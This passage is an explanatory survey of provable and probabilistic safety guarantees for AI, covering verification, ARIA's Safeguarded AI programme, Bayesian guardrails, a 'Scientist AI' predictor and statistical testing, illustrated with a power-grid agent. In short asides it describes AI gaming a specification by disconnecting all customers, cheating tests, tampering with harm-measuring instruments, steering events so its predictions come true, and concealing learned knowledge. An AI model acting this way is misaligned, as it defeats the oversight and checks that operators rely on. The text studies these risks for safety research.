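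| 6 | A probabilistic search that would eventually cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | A combination of levels 5 and 6, which may start where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | Level 7, plus a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is 0 |
| 10 | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

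Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10. Levels 6 and 7 fall short because they give only the converging kind. Level 8 still seems weak against an adversary, who will search whatever remains uncovered. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 enough for a formal proof, since people can read the small checker instead of the proof.

The two scales measure different things, and a high score on one doesn't make up for a low score on the other. The barrier proof for the line is short enough for level 10, but it gives no evidence that demand changes by at most 3 points.

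### What undecidability rules out

Some results in computer science, such as Rice's theorem, seem to make the whole project impossible. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what programs compute, rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

Suppose a procedure could determine, for every program, whether it would ever open connection 212. For any program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q in isolation and opens connection 212 if, and only if, Q finishes. Applying the procedure to the new program would then determine whether Q ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so the procedure for connection 212 can't exist either.

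If we now add a filter to the new program that discards every command to open connection 212, the program is certain never to open it. The proof takes one line, even if nobody knows whether Q finishes. Rice's theorem rules out a test that works for all programs, but many individual programs have easy proofs. A company can therefore refuse any program that comes without a proof. It will turn away some safe programs, which is usually acceptable.

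Omohundro replies to people who cite such results that the aim is to design systems whose safety can be proved, which does not require a method for verifying arbitrary software. Undecidability also requires unlimited memory, which no real computer has, but a real computer still has far too many possible states to check one by one.

The same confusion arose over a paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, which argues that it is mathematically impossible to ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never acts unsafely. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that many popular summaries present the paper as showing that complex AI cannot be designed without unintended consequences. If that reading were right, formal verification would be largely pointless, yet engineers verify useful programs all the time.

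### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The more serious objections concern the world model. NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, illustrates them well. Its engineers used a tool called PropCheck to prove that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. The proof didn't cover the physical landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes around 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce failures from 50 in 100 missions to about 40.

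Living things are even harder to model. In 2022 researchers simulated an unusually simple cell, made of 2 billion atoms, for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Critics conclude that a guarantee about how a new virus would affect people is nowhere near feasible. They also conclude that better theorem provers won't help much, because the hard parts are modelling and measurement.

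Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains the popular software-testing tool Hypothesis, likes formal verification but argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that its advocates claim too much for it. He says that if you verify an AI against a world model, "you've just moved [the problem] around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent that effort on asking directly what could go wrong.

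Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that the model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens when the model is less reliable. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks informal arguments don't depend on such beliefs. But Hatfield-Dodds can accept it and still object to the word "guarantee", because it implies a completeness that people don't claim when they list threats.

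Their other, more ambitious reply is that the most worrying AI systems are ones that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and such systems could exist only if the world were predictable enough to model accurately. So if AI can be that dangerous, good enough world models must be possible. But a neural network may contain an accurate model that people can't read or audit. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to export a larger fraction of what they have learned into provably safe code. If he is right, the gap between what networks have learned and what people can audit will shrink.

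The dispute over DNA synthesis machines shows how much the difficulty of a proof depends on the specification. Hatfield-Dodds understands Tegmark and Omohundro to be asking for machines that prove each sequence safe for humans, which he says would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answers that he meant something much simpler, in which a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences and the machine would only have to prove that it makes nothing else. That proof is feasible, but the board would have to answer the hard biological question of which sequences are safe.

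Ammann defends a more demanding version. She argues that to guarantee a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, a usual drawback of overapproximation. Her proposal is far more practical than simulating a body's 36 trillion cells, but it covers only harm by that route, and she concedes that the wider protective system she builds on it is beyond current capabilities.

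Hatfield-Dodds also argues that nobody can verify the weights of a modern AI model. Even a small model has a few billion weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Computers round numbers, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not apply to the real system. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that these guarantees don't concern the weights of large models, because the gatekeeper checks the outputs.

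Ammann thinks the approach suits fields with solid science behind them, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and is a poor fit for chatbots. Critics complain that advocates cite these well-understood fields to show that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of very advanced AI to show why guarantees matter. The complaint seems fair, because a proof about a grid controller, though valuable, offers little protection from a general-purpose AI that talks to millions of people. Ammann's best response is that many narrow guarantees, especially for critical infrastructure, would leave a dangerous AI with fewer things to attack.

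Another objection is that a proof describes a machine's design, and the buyer can't easily tell whether the actual machine matches it. Someone might have added a back door or made a faulty chip. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. Ammann suggests using cryptographic methods to tie a proof to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware, but her 2026 thesis still lists this among the problems that need more work.

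### What changed in 2025 and 2026

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme was meant to settle some of these arguments by building a working example. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis had three strands: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to produce AI systems that a gatekeeper could verify, and applications such as balancing electricity grids.

Dalrymple's plan also had a political aim, which was a global scientific consensus that the most advanced AI should operate only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In his simplified model of competition between AI developers, the developers would have reason to accept this restriction if the approach could make powerful AI safe to release within 15 years and the restricted AI meanwhile delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI.

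In June 2025 ARIA invited bids to run the machine-learning strand, planning to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation, but by November it had dropped the plan. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose AI would soon acquire many of the needed skills anyway, and that ARIA would probably have selected none of the applicants. ARIA put the money into a broader set of tools instead.

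ARIA then cancelled the next round of funding for applications such as grids and turned to cybersecurity. According to its programme page, the original demonstrations were supposed to offer a much safer way of releasing AI than a general chat interface. That plan assumed developers might keep high-risk AI off the open market, and ARIA says AI progress has proved that assumption false. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in her May 2026 thesis that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient.

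The rapid progress of AI therefore made the technical half of the original plan easier, because AI systems got better at finding proofs, but it left less time for the political half, which was to persuade everyone to require them.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because a program's behaviour is much easier to model than a city's. A decade ago HACMS, a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA, showed that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. The software included seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). Ammann acknowledges that the work needed for such proofs has grown steeply with the size of the system, so past successes were small, but she expects AI to change that.

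One early idea was a verified firewall for the equipment that runs power grids and water systems, much of which now communicates over the internet instead of dedicated wires. For the grid agent, this could stop an outsider from sending false commands, but it wouldn't stop the agent itself from choosing a bad one. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

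AI systems now produce large computer-checked proofs, and they can apply the same skill to programs. In his talk, Tegmark uses "vericoding" to mean that a person writes the specification and an AI writes both the program and the proof that it meets the specification. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering after decades on the fringe. The need for verification is also growing, because AI can write code faster than people can carefully review it. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, which would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. In 2026 ARIA invited some teams to build and verify the most ambitious security-critical systems they could, and others to attack them.

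When proofs are easy to produce, mistakes in the specification and the model matter more. Dalrymple notes that a proof checker is harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But the checker can't detect whether the specification leaves out something the company intended. If the specification requires only that no line exceed 100% of its rating, an AI can satisfy it by disconnecting every customer.

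Contradictory assumptions are even worse. Suppose one engineer writes that demand never moves the load by more than 3 points, and another adds that every storm moves it by at least 5, in a model where storms occur. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the AI can prove that the grid is safe or that it is unsafe, and the checker will accept both proofs. An engineer could catch this contradiction by asking for one example of a storm that the model allows. In a model with thousands of assumptions, written partly by AI, a contradiction may be much harder to notice. ARIA now funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and edge cases before they rely on a proof.

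## Probability bounds calculated from uncertain models

The barrier proof for the power line covered every change in demand of up to 3 points, however likely. If a company can't prove that no blackout will happen, it may still be able to calculate a bound on the probability of one. To do that, it needs probabilities for everything that could vary, and it rarely knows for certain which model they should come from.

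### Probability over what?

The claim "the probability of a blackout is at most 1 in 100" is incomplete until someone specifies what varies from case to case. For the grid agent, at least five things could vary.

| What varies | Grid example | What "1 in 100" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The system's outputs | The agent picks at random among commands that it rates about equally | In the same situation 100 times, it would pick a disastrous command about once |
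| The system's inputs | Demand, sensor readings, dispatchers' requests | About 1 in 100 of the situations it might meet ends in a blackout |
| The training run | Random starting weights, the order of the training examples | About 1 in 100 agents trained this way is dangerous |
| The world | Whether a worn joint fails tonight | The same command in the same conditions causes a blackout about once in 100 times |
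| Nothing, but the engineers don't know which model is true | Whether faults spread from line to line | The engineers give 1% weight to a model in which a blackout is certain |

Suppose the company runs forty copies of one trained agent. If 1 in 100 is the chance that training produced a dangerous agent, there is a 1% chance that all forty copies are dangerous. If each copy instead has an independent 1 in 100 chance of a disastrous output, the chance of at least one disaster is about 33%.

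The last row concerns whether faults spread between lines, which is an unknown fact rather than a random event. Running the agent for longer won't average this uncertainty out, although more data might settle it. The engineers can average over the models they consider possible or use the most pessimistic one. Most of the methods below are compromises between the two.

### When proof for every scenario is out of reach

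He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, argue that engineers should usually aim for a proven bound on the failure rate instead of a proof for every scenario. Embodied AI means AI that controls a physical machine, such as a car or a surgical robot. The paper defines the machine's residual risk as

E[f(x)], with x drawn from P(x; φ, π)

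Here x is a scenario (a whole sequence of events), and f(x) is 1 if the machine fails in it and 0 otherwise. The distribution P depends on how the machine behaves (φ) and how its surroundings behave (π). E is the average, so the residual risk is the failure rate. The goal is to prove that this rate is below a threshold θ.

The case for probability bounds is mostly practical. The number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of variables needed to describe the surroundings. A proof that covers every unusual case also needs a very loose overapproximation. The paper reports no known case of a self-driving car proven free of crashes in real traffic. People already accept machines that sometimes fail, and the paper cites thresholds of 1 in a billion per flight hour for aircraft and 1 in 10,000 per item for robots that handle objects.

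Proof still has a role in this scheme. Engineers first prove that the machine never fails in some set of manageable scenarios, then bound the failure rate in the rest by adding four terms:

failure rate in simulation + sampling error + error in the simulated machine + error in the simulated surroundings < θ

For the grid agent, these might be 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4%, which add up to 0.8% and meet a limit of 1%. More simulation reduces the sampling error, but the company can prove the bound only if it can prove that its simulated grid distorts the failure rate by at most 0.4 percentage points. He and colleagues admit that this is hard and suggest research directions, not a finished method.

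The paper also separates the parts of the environment that react to the agent from those that don't. Weather doesn't depend on what the grid agent does, so a probability distribution can describe it. People may change their behaviour because of the agent, and some may attack it, so the paper treats them as adversaries within limits set by law and expert knowledge.

### Choosing a cautious theory

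Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, tackle ignorance about which model is true. They imagine a committee whose members each have a theory of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee acts only when its most worried member thinks the risk is acceptable, the true risk must be acceptable too. The drawback is that one badly mistaken member could then veto everything, so the method also considers how well each theory fits the evidence:

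1. Give every theory a prior weight, which is its probability before any data.
2. Multiply each prior weight by the probability that the theory gave to the observed data, then rescale so that the weights add up to 1. The results are the posterior weights.
3. For a proposed action, work out the probability of harm under each theory.
4. Find the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. This is the cautious theory.
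5. Block the action if the cautious theory's probability of harm is above the limit.

In symbols, the cautious theory τ̃ is the one that maximises

P(τ | D) × P(harm | x, τ, D)

where τ is a theory, D is the data and x is the proposed action in its context. The bound is the harm that τ̃ predicts, without the weight.

The theorem for independent data assumes that each observation is a separate draw from the same distribution. It shows that, with probability 1, there comes a point after which

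P(harm | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(harm | x, τ̃, D)

where τ* is the true theory. The proof is short. As data accumulate, the true theory eventually has more weight than any other. From then on, a rival can have the largest product only if it predicts more harm than the true theory, because it has less weight. The theorem doesn't tell the company when that point has come, though.

Suppose the engineers have three theories about how often one line fault causes another, and each implies a different risk for the command "open connection 212". They start with prior weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. Then they look at ten faults, three of which spread. (All the numbers are invented.)

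| Theory | Chance that a fault spreads | Prior weight | Posterior weight | Blackout risk of the command | Weight × risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 24% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 68% | 1% | 0.68% |
| C | 60% | 20% | 7% | 20% | 1.45% |

The cautious theory is C, so the bound is 20%. If the limit for a single command is 5%, the guardrail blocks this command. A guardrail that used the average risk, about 2.2%, would allow it.

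Suppose C puts the risk at 8% instead of 20%. C's product falls to 0.58%, B becomes the cautious theory, and the bound drops to 1%. If C is true, the real risk is eight times the bound. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because after only ten faults C doesn't yet have the most weight.

### When the agent's actions shape the data

The grid agent's observations aren't independent, since each command changes what it sees next, so the true theory may never come to dominate. Bengio and colleagues therefore use a weaker fact: with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. If the true theory is correct about the data, 1 divided by its weight doesn't rise on average. The chance that this quantity ever reaches 20 times its starting value, which would mean the weight had fallen to a twentieth of its prior, is therefore at most 1 in 20.

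One bound follows directly:

P(harm | true theory) ≤ (largest weight × risk) ÷ (δ × prior weight of the true theory)

If δ = 5% and C is the true theory, the bound is 1.45% ÷ (0.05 × 0.2) = 145%, which is useless because no probability exceeds 100%.

The better bound uses a shortlist. Theories are ranked by posterior weight, and each one is kept if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is on the shortlist at every moment. The highest risk that any shortlisted theory predicts is then a valid bound.

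In the example, α = 0.009 is small enough whichever theory is true. All three theories stay on the list after ten faults, so the bound is 20%. If the engineers observe forty faults and twelve spread, A and C both drop below 0.5% and come off the list, so the bound falls to B's 1%.

The 5% is a chance over the data that the company might have collected, corresponding to a confidence level of 95%, and not the chance of a blackout. Choosing α also requires some idea of the true theory's prior weight. If there are three theories, the company can use the smallest of their weights, but if there are infinitely many, the weights have to shrink towards zero, so no α is small enough for all of them.

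The shortlist can also help prevent tampering with the instruments that a company uses to record harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the instruments record it. The two fit the data equally well until someone tampers with the instruments, and a small enough α will probably keep both on the list until then. If tampering counts as harm under the theory about real harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

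### A test with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden string of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay. Each of the 1,024 possible strings is a theory. The agent gives the theories equal weight at the start and learns from the noisy reward after each pull. If a reward is above a threshold, roughly the average payout of the best arm, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so seeking high rewards conflicts with staying safe. The experiment ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 pulls each.

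The shortlist guardrail's results depended heavily on α. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, though sometimes with more deaths and less reward. The cautious-theory guardrail was about as strict as the shortlist guardrail with a low α, even though the experiment violated the cautious-theory guardrail's assumption that the data are independent.

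Knowing the true risk of each action doesn't help much if the limit is too generous. A guardrail that used the true theory, which a real guardrail wouldn't have, still let the agent die often when the limit was a 10% risk of explosion per pull. At that risk, 25 pulls give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

The experiment also measured how often the shortlist bound was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of α, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly because the bound held for safer actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, it was usually too low. With 1,024 equally weighted theories, the theorem gives no guarantee unless α is below about 0.001, and at such low values the guardrail is extremely strict. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the mathematics than for the guardrail's practical usefulness.

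### If the true theory isn't on the list

All these bounds assume that the true theory has a prior weight above zero. If the engineers leave it out, its weight stays at zero however much data they collect. Suppose a coin is fair, but they consider only the theories that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. The weights will swing between the two theories forever, and each theory's weight will at times come as close to 100% as you like.

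Often the weight does settle, on whichever wrong theory best predicts the data. But a theory can predict ordinary days very well and still be badly wrong about blackouts. If A, B and C all assume that the protective relays work, all three may put the risk at 1% when it is really 30%.

A very broad set of theories, such as all possible computer programs, is more likely to include the true one. But its weights are much harder to calculate, and it includes alarming theories that fit any data and could block harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues list both as open problems. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour could help with the excess caution.

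### The chance of training a dangerous predictor

In practice a neural network would have to estimate the weights, and its mistakes might all favour the same harmful plan. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to bound the chance of ending up with such a network. They propose a "Scientist AI" built around a predictor that estimates how probable statements are and isn't meant to have goals of its own.

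The design uses training data that distinguish facts from claims, so "the manufacturer said the relay is safe" doesn't count as evidence that someone measured the relay and found it safe. This should teach the predictor to explain what people say instead of imitating them. The training dataset is fixed, and the predictor is never rewarded for what happens after someone uses its predictions. A guardrail withholds any prediction whose release would raise the estimated probability of harm too much.

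The main theorem is about probability over training runs:

P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

A predictor is dangerous if using it, even behind its guardrail, raises the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount compared with withholding every prediction. If the randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how far they are from the ideal honest answers, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share. If R were 1 in 10 million and C were 100, the chance of training a dangerous predictor would be at most 1 in 100,000. The proof takes only a few lines because the overall share of dangerous predictors is a weighted average of the groups' shares.

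The bound therefore depends on R and C, and the paper concedes that neither can be computed directly in practice. It argues that R is small because large harms require many coordinated mistakes. For example, a chatbot's guardrail might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users for the chatbot to seriously harm them all. If 1 in 100 predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

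This number is misleading, although the paper offers it only as an illustration and the theorem doesn't assume independence. A predictor with one systematic error, such as underestimating every harm that builds up slowly, could make all 10,000 mistakes together. The appendix does acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if training barely penalises the relevant mistakes.

The full safety argument needs several assumptions:

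- Dangerous predictors are rare in every group, so R is small.
- Training doesn't happen to favour them, so C isn't large.
- No part of training depends on the consequences of using the predictor, including the choice of which saved version to keep.
- Nobody has rigged the prior weights or the data to steer events.
- An ideal honest predictor behind the same guardrail would be safe enough over the whole period of use, even if many small risks each pass the guardrail.
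- Withholding a prediction is the cautious choice.

The last assumption is a poor fit for a power grid, where doing nothing is rarely safe.

The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, misuse of accurate predictions, hostile queries, agents built on top of the predictor, or interactions between several predictors. It doesn't cover hazards that can't be inferred from the data either, because it measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the dataset. If the data contain no evidence of a corroded joint in a power line, a predictor that calls the line safe counts as honest, and the resulting blackout doesn't count against the predictor under the theorem.

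Bengio, Richardson and colleagues address the objection that a capable predictor might learn to change the world so that its predictions come true. They reply that training never uses the results of released predictions, so the predictor gets no reward for doing this. A forecast can still affect what it forecasts, as when a warning of a power shortage makes people charge their batteries. The predictor therefore has to estimate what would happen if the forecast were released. If several forecasts would each come true once released, ordinary code chooses among them by rules that people can audit.

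Another objection is that the predictor might not report something it has learned. Under the proposed design, it states its reasons as sentences and gives each one a probability, which makes a false explanation harder to keep consistent. The paper acknowledges that this solves only part of the problem, since a network may contain knowledge that it can't put into words. Some critics also think that a system without goals would be too limited to compete. The paper responds that separate, auditable code can run searches and experiments while the predictor only answers questions.

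Researchers could test the claim about R by searching for dangerous predictors among many random ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, though a search that found none wouldn't prove it. For now, the theorem is useful for showing which conditions would have to hold, but it doesn't give a number that a regulator could compare with a limit.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

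Hansson's objection that a calculated probability leaves out the chance of a mistake applies to these bounds too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include that chance. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, a risk calculation gives only P(X | A), and the total risk is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report estimates the risk of disaster at one in a billion. You think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The possible flaw alone then contributes a risk of one in a million, which makes the total risk about a thousand times the reported figure.

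A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. One study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all of them received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into three kinds:

- The theory may be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.
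- The model may leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected at most 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the contribution of lithium-7.
- The calculation may contain a slip. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

For the grid agent, suppose the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000 for the theory, 1 in 100 for the model and 1 in 1,000 for the calculation. The chance that the argument is flawed is then about 1.1%. If the risk of a blackout is 10% when the argument is flawed, the company's bound rises from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 320, which still meets a limit of 1 in 100. The correction matters much more for tiny probabilities than for moderate ones. A computer-checked proof would nearly eliminate calculation errors, but most of the chance of a flaw here comes from the model.

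Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar allowance for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system proved to meet its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 3.65 million commands, this lower bound is 99.6% if ε is one in a billion, but 2.6% if ε is one in a million.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. The chance that such a figure is wrong is far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

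A safety analysis for an earlier American collider put the chance of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. The argument took around 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues calculate that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. The analysis did have a flaw, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless, when nobody would be around to notice if the Earth hadn't survived. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate was below 1 in a trillion per year, so the original bound was correct even though the argument for it was flawed.

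The formula's weak point is P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that people have very little idea what number to use for it. They also consider the objection that their own argument could be wrong. Even if there were a 90% chance of that, the one-in-a-billion estimate would rise to about one in ten million.

Their main remedy is to find independent arguments for the same conclusion. The later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider gave several reasons why any black holes it produced would be harmless. Accepted physics implies that they would evaporate. If they didn't, any dangerous kind should already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The grid company could combine a proof with tests, but if both rely on the same demand records, an error in those records could undermine both.

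### Using a set of models instead of an average

Another remedy is to treat the choice of model as Knightian uncertainty, like the dispatcher's behaviour in the line model. The company then gives the models no weights and requires the agent to meet the limit in all of them. The bound for the command to open connection 212 is then 20%, regardless of the probability anyone assigns to theory C. This avoids arguments about prior weights, which are often the least defensible numbers in the calculation. The shortlist method lies between the two approaches, because it uses weights to choose the set of models but not afterwards.

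A wider set usually gives a higher bound, but one that is less likely to be wrong. Suppose a narrow set gives a bound of 1 in 1,000 with a 5% chance that the truth lies outside it, and a wider set gives 1 in 250 with a 0.5% chance. If the risk outside the set is 10% in both cases, the total comes to about 0.6% for the narrow set and 0.45% for the wider one, so the company would be better off relying on the wider set's bound. If it keeps widening the set, though, the bound eventually approaches 100%.

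A set of models doesn't protect against a mistake that all of them share, or against a slip in the calculation. For this reason, Ord and colleagues warn that conservative assumptions aren't enough. But the company can also use a range for the unknown term in their formula, which is the risk if the argument is flawed. If nobody can defend an estimate of that risk, it could be anything from 0 to 1. A claimed risk of one in a billion, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flawed argument, then becomes a range from about one in a billion to about 1 in 1,000. To lower the top of that range, the company has to make the argument more reliable.

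## Probability bounds estimated from tests

The company can also run the agent many times and count the blackouts. This requires no theory of how faults spread and no prior weights. For a limit such as 1 in 100, it takes fairly few runs. But tests can't establish very small probabilities, and the bound holds only for conditions like those tested.

### What a clean record proves

B covers ten years, so one trial is a ten-year run of the agent on a simulated grid. Let p be the unknown probability that a run includes a large blackout. If the runs are independent, the probability that n runs all pass is

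(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose they do all pass. The company can then reject any value of p that would have made such a clean record very unlikely, say less than 5% likely. The largest value it can't reject is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 test runs without a blackout, the company can state with 95% confidence that the probability of a blackout is at most 1%. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three.

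A much safer agent, with a true risk of 1 in 10,000, would pass all 300 runs 97% of the time, but the company could still claim only that the risk is at most 1%. To claim a bound of 1 in 10,000, it would need 30,000 clean runs.

The runs also have to be independent. Suppose the company has only 30 weather histories and uses each one ten times, and whether the agent fails depends only on the weather. The 300 runs then count as 30, and the bound is about 10%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops the assumption of independence by treating the chance of failing straight after a failure as a separate unknown.

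### The bound and its confidence level

The 1% and the 95% are different numbers, and the company can trade one for the other without running any more tests:

| Confidence level | Bound after 300 clean runs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.23% |
| 90% | 0.76% |
| 95% | 0.99% |
| 99% | 1.5% |
| 99.9% | 2.3% |

The 95% confidence level means that if many companies tested their agents this way, at least 95% of their bounds would hold. It doesn't mean that an agent that passed has a 95% chance of having a risk below 1%. If 99 of every 100 agents submitted for testing had a 2% risk and the other had none, few of the risky agents would pass 300 runs, but they would still make up about one in five of the agents that passed.

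Testing several versions makes it more likely that one passes by luck. An agent with a true risk of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 runs. If the company trains and tests 20 such agents, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) point out that more evidence can raise confidence in a claim about failure rates but will rarely remove all doubt. As in the formula of Ord and colleagues, the remaining doubt can matter more than the bound. If engineers are 95% confident that the risk is at most 1%, and they assume that failure is certain otherwise, the total risk could be about 6%. A regulator who sets a limit of 1% therefore needs to say how much confidence the evidence must provide.

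If some runs fail, the same reasoning leads to the Clopper-Pearson bound, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. With x failures in n runs, the upper bound is the p for which

Σₖ₌₀ˣ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs fail, so the left side is the probability of at most x failures. One failure in 300 runs raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%. To bring the bound back to 1%, the company needs 473 runs in total with only one failure, or 628 with only two.

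The full Clopper-Pearson interval also has a lower end, the p that would make x or more failures just as unlikely. A 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so with no failures its upper end is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n. Statisticians call the interval "exact" because it uses the formula above rather than an approximation, but it can still miss the true p up to 5% of the time.

### A billion hours without a failure

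Engineers sometimes need far smaller probabilities. Aircraft systems, for example, are commonly limited to one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this limit would take about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years, of testing without a failure.

Two papers from 1993 are the classic statements of this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. An engineer who tested 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see a single failure.

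Fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program failed on 98% of inputs at first and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after programmers had removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Later bugs are harder to find because they rarely cause failures. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite data on large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years. They add that a repair can introduce a new fault, so clean runs from before a repair are not automatically evidence that the new version is reliable.

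AI systems can accumulate test hours faster because many copies of a program can run at once. A service running a million copies could collect 3 billion hours in about four months. But by then the public would already have been exposed to the risk that the test was supposed to measure.

Simulation is the other shortcut. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system which receives one input a day could reach their target in 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. The grid agent would issue about 1.1 billion commands in 300 ten-year runs. At a tenth of a second per command, a hundred computers could simulate them in about two weeks. But the resulting bound would apply only to blackouts in the simulation, so the company would have to add the simulation errors that He and colleagues list.

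Multiplying two failure probabilities gives the chance that both systems fail only if they fail independently. If the agent and a separate backup each fail in 1 run in 1,000, and do so independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million, and about 3,000 clean runs would be enough to test each. But Littlewood and Strigini report that when separate teams write programs for the same task, the programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Similarly, a storm that confuses the agent may well confuse the backup.

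According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at the standard's strictest safety level, while another part states that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate that way.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the system around the software so that nobody has to rely on such extreme figures. They cite British nuclear industry guidelines that never allowed an analysis to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant needs other protection as well.

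### What earlier evidence can add

An engineer usually knows something about a system before testing it, and Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini show that this helps less than one might hope. Someone who starts in near-total ignorance and sees t hours without a failure should give even odds that the system will last another t hours. Even odds of lasting a billion hours therefore require a billion hours of testing without a failure.

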